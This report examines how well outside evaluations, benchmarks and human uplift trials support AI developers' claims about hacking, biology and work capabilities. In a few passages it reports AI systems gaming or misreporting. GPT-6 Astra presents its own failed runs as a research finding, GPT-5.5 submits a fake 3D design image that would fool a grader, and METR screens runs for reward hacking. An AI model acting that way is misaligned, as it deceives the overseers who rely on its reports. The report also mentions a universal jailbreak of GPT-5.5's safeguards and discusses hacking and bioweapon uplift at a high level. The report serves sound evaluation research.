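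The problems also differed. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports scores on a private set of 290 problems labelled 28 February 2025, so OpenAI must have used an earlier set in December. If the released o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, chance differences in which problems were included would shift its score by only about 3.5 points in either direction. A harder mix of problems could explain more of the gap, but probably not all of it.

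Some critics worried instead that OpenAI had seen the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been clearer about the relationship. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Neither the 25% nor the 10% score shows whether this access helped o3. Comparing its score on the holdout problems with its score on the rest would be a better check.

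OpenAI's claim was therefore accurate, as far as anyone has shown, for a configuration that customers could not buy, but it was a poor guide to the product they got. Someone worried about misuse might still prefer the 25% figure, since it is closer to the most that o3 could do. The dispute does not affect OpenAI's safety verdict that o3 was below High in hacking, biology and self-improvement, because that verdict did not depend on FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but that result is for a much newer model and does not support the original claim about o3.

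The same announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This time the benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, also tested the model. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation got 99.9% when it ran the model through a "provider adapter", but 62.7% with its standard harness. The outside test confirmed OpenAI's number but showed that about 37 points of it depended on the setup.

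### METR's second measurement

Outside evaluators' figures also change when they repeat their measurements. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its time horizon measurements, with new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR had expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and had revised another 53. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

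The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets, for seven models that METR measured both times.

| Model | Change | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| o3 | +29% | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |
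| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | −35% | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | −57% | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] |

Six of the seven new estimates fall inside the old intervals, and the seventh, for GPT-4 version 1106, is just below the old lower limit. This is a good result, but it was an easier test of the intervals than it seems, because METR calculated them to allow for an entirely new set of tasks and 155 of the original 170 stayed in the suite, some in revised form.

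METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, it lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria, which METR took as fair evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

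A 55% change in the estimate would not affect most conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous capability. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours 20 minutes to about 3 hours 35 minutes, which would still be far below a danger level of 40 hours. But the new estimate would have crossed a warning level of three hours, even though the model had not changed. A developer would have avoided this surprise by comparing the warning level with the top of the old interval (4 hours 41 minutes) instead of the central estimate.

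The new estimates were generally lower for old models and higher for recent ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The human comparison is also weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

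METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records further corrections. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The page also explains why outside results can arrive late or not at all. METR first tests scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, METR had no time horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

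### The joint government test of o1

Government institutes sometimes get access to a model before release, when their findings could still affect the developer's decision. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 together in late 2024 and shared their first findings with OpenAI before it released the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The US team used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. Given ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt, o1 solved 45% of the tasks, and the best older model tested solved 35%. The UK team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On the challenges it rated "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best older model. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 and the best older model each solved 46%.

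These results broadly fit OpenAI's rating of o1 as Low in hacking, because o1 looked similar to models that were already available. Even its lead on Cybench was only four tasks, and each of the two scores has a standard error of about 8 points by the institutes' method. But the institutes did not endorse the rating, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or ready for release.

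On OpenAI's own test, o1 had scored much lower, solving 13% of professional-level CTFs within 12 attempts. The exercises were different, so this does not contradict the 45% on Cybench, but it does show that "professional-level" is an imprecise description of difficulty. If OpenAI had set an indicative threshold of 30%, o1 would have been below it on OpenAI's tasks and above it on the US institute's.

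The joint report also weakens OpenAI's case for relying on tests of a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI argued that later training had mainly improved how o1 followed instructions and formats, but these were the areas where the institutes' early version had trouble. It made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They cautioned that a version better optimised for using tools might do better on many of the tests, which would make the later training a reason to test again.

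The short access period made the results more uncertain. The institutes wrote that users would probably discover techniques that improved o1's performance, and that the institutes' own spending on each task was much less than a human expert would cost. Their error bars covered randomness in the model and the choice of tasks, but not the choice of agent. But they also had help that few companies have, from specialists at the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency who read transcripts of the attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

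### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supported the general direction of this claim, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

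Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that this failure was weak evidence of the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first.

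About a month later, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The table also includes GPT-5.5, with figures from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and AISI's later report.

| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 | No |
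| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | No |

AISI's finding that Mythos could not complete "Cooling Tower" therefore held for only about a month. It remains correct for the weights AISI tested, but it would have misled readers who applied it to Mythos Preview in general, and the name did not indicate that there were two versions. AISI concluded that a model's capabilities can jump noticeably without a new release. Chance may also have contributed, since a model that completes a range 15% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 20% of the time.

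The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also closer than the percentages make it look. AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation put GPT-5.5 2.8 points ahead of Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. It gave Mythos Preview 68.6%, instead of the 73% AISI had published earlier. The scores in that comparison are all consistent with 21 tasks run five times each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 had three more successful runs out of 105 than Mythos Preview.

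AISI's results for GPT-5.5 are consistent with OpenAI's system cards, in which hacking scores had been rising quickly. They also suggest that the capabilities of Anthropic's model were not peculiar to one company's training. But they don't show whether GPT-5.5 meets the part of OpenAI's definition of High that concerns well-defended targets, since AISI's ranges have no defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

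### Was Mythos's hacking ability overstated?

Anthropic had warned that Mythos found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. By May, security specialists were reacting more calmly, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and some thought the public response was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits in outside tests.

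Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack), two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together.

Epoch AI's results on exploitation agreed with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's tests, earlier models could rarely write exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, while Mythos Preview often did. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and plotted the scores against time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about how far apart the two models were.

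Epoch AI also explained why some observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many published comparisons used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. On several benchmarks, both models also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed large gaps.

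This review is only partly independent, because Epoch AI compiled the index from other people's results, including OpenAI's system cards, a launch post by Anthropic and an Anthropic benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 100%. If a developer had failed to draw out an older model's full capabilities, that error would have affected the trend line. AISI's ranges and the public exploit benchmarks are better evidence that the jump was real, since Anthropic did not run them.

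The evidence on discovery was much weaker. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The number of flaws found depends on how much people search as well as how good their tools are, so extra searching alone could explain the increase.

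The companies that used Mythos were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These expert reports are useful, but they do not compare Mythos with an older model given the same budget.

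The closest thing to such a comparison came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose developers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The security startup AISLE similarly claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

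Both cases have limits, because a heavily checked program may have few flaws left for any tool to find, and recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than searching millions of lines for it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which save human reviewers a lot of time. On this reading, Anthropic's claim of a leap held up for exploiting flaws but remained unproven for finding them.

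### Testing models on real work

Hacking benchmarks resemble real attacks more closely than general benchmarks resemble the work that developers advertise. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model used computers and browsers to handle "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Epoch AI tested such claims on its own jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this first test covered six models and 11 tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

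A score of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

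Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

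The gap is probably a poor guide to other workplaces, because the tasks come from one small organisation and the first version of the test had only 11, so a few could change the average considerably. Another outside benchmark ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Two models can score equally on a general index while each is clearly better at some kinds of work, and a buyer or safety evaluator usually cares about a particular kind.

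Hand grading makes tests like Epoch's slow, but automated grading has its own errors. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing but fake image of a 3D design. A grader had to open the project file to notice, so an AI grader that cannot reliably operate the software would have missed it. An outside benchmark that uses an AI grader can therefore overstate a model's ability, just as a developer's own benchmark can.

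### What outsiders cannot see

Outside evaluators usually have to take the developer's word for which version of a model they are using, and they cannot check whether its training data contained the answers. Private tasks reduce the risk of such contamination, and METR runs open-weight models on its private tasks only through providers that agree to keep no data. But private tests are hard for others to check, and published benchmarks can be flawed. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had reviewed another eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and found too little information to assess the other four.

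Safety filters cause a different problem. A developer may add software that blocks dangerous requests before or after the model answers, and an evaluator who uses the public product tests the model and the filter together. Suppose that a model could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, but the filter blocks 40% of them, easy and hard alike. The evaluator will see a score of

0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.48

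or 48%, and may conclude that the model is much weaker than it is. Sayash Kapoor, whose work on open-world evaluations with Kirgis and others raised similar concerns about benchmarks, argued that outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had this weakness, because a refusal could look like inability.

The error is harder to detect if the filter passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model solves 30% of the tasks it receives, the total score in the example rises to 60%. The evaluator sees only right and wrong answers, with no refusals to signal a problem.

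When refusals are visible, evaluators can report them separately. In the first example, the model solves 48% of the tasks, fails 12% and refuses 40%, so its ability on the full set is somewhere between 48% and 88%. OpenAI did a version of this calculation for GPT-5.2's biology results. The range is less misleading than a single score of 48%, and its width shows readers that they shouldn't use the test for a rule-out.

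A filtered score is still useful for measuring what an ordinary user can get from the product, as long as the filter works. The unfiltered score measures what someone could do after getting past the filter or stealing the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a low hacking score for Fable 5.1 could be accurate for its customers but badly understate what the underlying model can do.

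Government institutes can partly avoid this problem because developers may give them model versions with fewer safeguards. The version of o1 that the US and UK institutes tested lacked some of the released model's safeguards. Digital Watch likewise notes that AISI's GPT-5.5 results may not reflect what ordinary users can do with the model.

AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. An evaluator who had counted the model's refusals as inability would have underestimated what it could do for anyone who knew the technique. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

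## Trials with human participants

Most benchmarks and cyber ranges measure what a model can do by itself, but a verdict about misuse is about what people can do with the model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, depends on how much a model helps people who have basic technical training. A model could answer every question on a virology test and still fall below that threshold if novices could not turn its answers into working experiments, or it could have mediocre scores and exceed the threshold if it supplied the one thing novices lacked.

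### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can test such a claim directly with an uplift trial. They recruit people who resemble the users described in the threshold, randomly assign each to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that these studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment, governance and safety.

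A trial needs a control group because some people would succeed without the model. In biology trials, the control group usually has the internet but no AI, since anyone planning an attack can already use a search engine. Random assignment spreads talent and experience about evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. Graders should be able to measure the outcome without knowing which group a person was in.

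If a trial finds no statistically significant difference, the model may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. To rule out a large uplift, a developer needs the upper end of the confidence interval to be low, which takes many participants, especially when few people in either group succeed.

### RAND's hacking trial and retest

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had AI tools, with models including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI tools. Participants tried to complete three attack chains, each from start to finish.

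Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. RAND treats the 18-point increase as limited evidence. If half of the 157 participants were novices, for example, and half of those novices had AI, each novice group would have had about 39 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

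Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but not a steady advantage throughout the attack.

Models did much better when evaluators tested them alone. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring over ten years of human experience. RAND's participants may have failed to elicit this ability from the models. Safeguards also hindered them, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages.

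RAND published this study on 28 May 2026 and a very different result four weeks later. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process stalled. In the first study, people using chatbots had failed at the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them.

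The improvement has at least two possible causes, because RAND changed the model and the software at the same time. Claude Code runs commands, reads the errors and tries again by itself, whereas a person using a chatbot has to carry out its advice and report what happened.

| | Chatbot used by a participant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
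| Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Testing the two missing combinations of models and tools would separate their effects. Project Naptime's results suggest that better tools alone could explain the change, but only if the 2025 models were good enough to use them. Running Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent on RAND's challenges would probably be cheap. If it solved the harder chains, that would mean the first trial understated what attackers could already do in 2025. If it failed, newer models would explain more of the change.

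The retest also changed who operated the model. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, without a control group, so the retest did not measure uplift. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but no novices took part. In at least one case, a model also built on a different model's progress on the target, which saved time and money, so a fresh attempt might cost more.

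The first trial mildly supports OpenAI's verdicts that o3 and GPT-5 were below High in hacking. The retest used later models from another company, and the challenges had no active defenders, so it does not contradict those verdicts, but it does contradict any forecast that amateurs would remain unable to complete such attacks with AI. The May report was already out of date as a basis for that forecast when it appeared, because the retest describes capabilities as of April.

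### Novices in a biology laboratory

Early laboratory trials were small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested.

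Anthropic then helped to sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site, which ran the trial, assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

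The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly have been between about 2% and 17%.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the internet group's success rate was so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

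Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended almost every session, but leaving out dropouts weakens random assignment's protection against bias. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

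After seeing how few people had finished, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that people using models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is compatible with no benefit, but it makes an average uplift much above 2.6 times unlikely for similar participants using mid-2025 models.

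The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training with them, yet 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models thought less of them as the weeks passed. Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions know what to ask and can spot a bad answer.

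In an account published by METR (2026), one of its authors says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The author proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on each new model still predict results with human participants. But if a model's weights are public, the developer can't tighten its safeguards after release, and a trial that finishes after release comes too late.

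### The Virology Capabilities Test

The same generation of models had much more alarming results on tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. In its hardest form, a person or model must pick every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

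In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices this test and seven other sets of digital biology tasks, with and without access to several models. The table combines their results on the virology test with the experts' average and later scores for two Claude models. Anthropic reported the Opus 4.5 score, and the other comes from *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

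| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists without AI | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 47.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if a reader takes it as a ratio of scores. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so

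odds ratio = [*p*(with) / (1 − *p*(with))] / [*p*(without) / (1 − *p*(without))]

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The uplift is still large, and the whole interval is well above 1.

The study has weaknesses that its interval does not reflect. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models rather than being randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison with virologists is also uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The 47 people who did the programming tasks had scientific backgrounds and were randomly assigned to conditions.

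Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A developer that relied on the first score would have overestimated what those novices could get from the models, while the second score alone would have led it to underestimate what the models could do alone. Safeguards do not seem to explain the gap, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

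Access to models did not raise scores on one task, a long virology problem. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

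*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Participants in both studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference. But the people, tasks and measures also differed, so the studies cannot show how much of the gap comes from the need for hands-on work.

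### Planning trials in system cards

Developers' own trials have mostly tested written plans. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it. Anthropic noted that a similarly designed experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and saw the change as a warning sign. It also acknowledged that a written plan does not test practical skill or access to materials.

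Anthropic later asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, any one of which would probably make it unworkable. The Opus 4.5 card gives the scores and failure counts for three models.

| Model | Average score with the model | Score relative to control group | Critical failures, of 18 |
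|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

The Opus 4.5 trial allowed four days and the Opus 4 trial two, so the ratios are a fairer comparison than the raw scores. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said that a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of increasing ability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97. The control group's average must have been about 33.9%, and if it had been half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

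The card's text gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval for the ratio. Because the measured ratio was so close to 2, the trial could not show that the true uplift was below 2. Anthropic's verdict that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards also rested on other evidence, and the company called its thresholds highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. The trial gives reasonable support for the claim that experts with Opus 4.5 still made serious mistakes, but very little for any claim about whether the true uplift was above or below 2.

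According to *Section 2*, participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none produced a complete protocol. If Anthropic counted failures as it had for Opus 4.5, this result passed the mark it had set for that model. By then, Anthropic had changed its thresholds and listed the protocol trial as evidence about known weapons, although in the Opus 4.5 card it had been a test for the higher ASL-4 level.

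For novel weapons, Anthropic ran a separate trial in which biology PhD graduates tried to plan a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. More than a dozen specialists also rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which Anthropic treated as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts would have counted as a sign of CB-2 ability, but no expert gave a 4.

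### Do the biology trials support the verdicts?

The Active Site trial is consistent with OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, since novices with access to o3 and several other leading models gained little in the laboratory. It cannot confirm that judgement, because participants chose freely among the models and the interval includes a large uplift. It provides even weaker evidence about GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last two weeks.

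Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. The planning trial gave it actual reason for concern, and the later laboratory trial did not remove the uncertainty. The laboratory trial was too small to justify a firm rule-out and had not been run when Anthropic had to decide, though its result arguably makes the precaution look less urgent than the written plans did.

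Neither kind of trial reproduces the threat. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so completing them does not show that someone could assemble a weapon alone. A determined attacker might also practise for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it with those available in 2023, whereas the control group had the internet as it was in 2025.

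Trials provide the least evidence about experts, who matter most for the higher capability thresholds. The trial author whose account METR published wants researchers to start piloting studies with experts now, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. The verdicts have also become less certain. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

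### Experienced programmers

The clearest case of a benchmark overstating how useful a model was to people comes from software. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

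In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own test suite, and from that result alone, one might have expected it to save the developers time. The two results are compatible because the test suite measures whether a model can finish a self-contained task, while the developers had to fit the model's work into large projects they already knew well.

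METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on time taken.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than the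 estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

The original slowdown was a sound finding about early-2025 tools in one setting, but a poor guide to programmers' work a year later. It did not overturn a lab's safety verdict, because failing to speed up a skilled programmer is different from failing to reach a danger threshold. It also shows that a model's success when tested alone may be weak evidence of its value to someone already good at the job.

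Surveys are quicker than trials, but they rely on people's estimates of their own gains, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Gains in value and speed can differ because AI may lead people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

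Anthropic used self-reports in its verdict that Opus 4.5 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had decided that a median productivity gain below threefold would rule out the threshold, and the median estimate among the 18 employees it surveyed was twofold. If employees overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's study did, the true gain was even further below threefold, so this bias would not have led Anthropic to rule out the threshold wrongly.

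## What released models did in use

Trials and benchmarks use exercises designed in advance. Using models on real software and networks provides a different check, because one confirmed success disproves a claim that a model cannot do something. The table lists the main public cases from 2024 to 2026, all involving hacking.

| Case | Model | Earlier verdict | What people contributed | Verdict contradicted? |
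|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw found in SQLite, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No evidence of "strong dangerous capabilities" | The scaffold and an earlier bug to start from | No |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude, version not named | No match possible | Targets, framework, approval of main decisions | Cannot tell |
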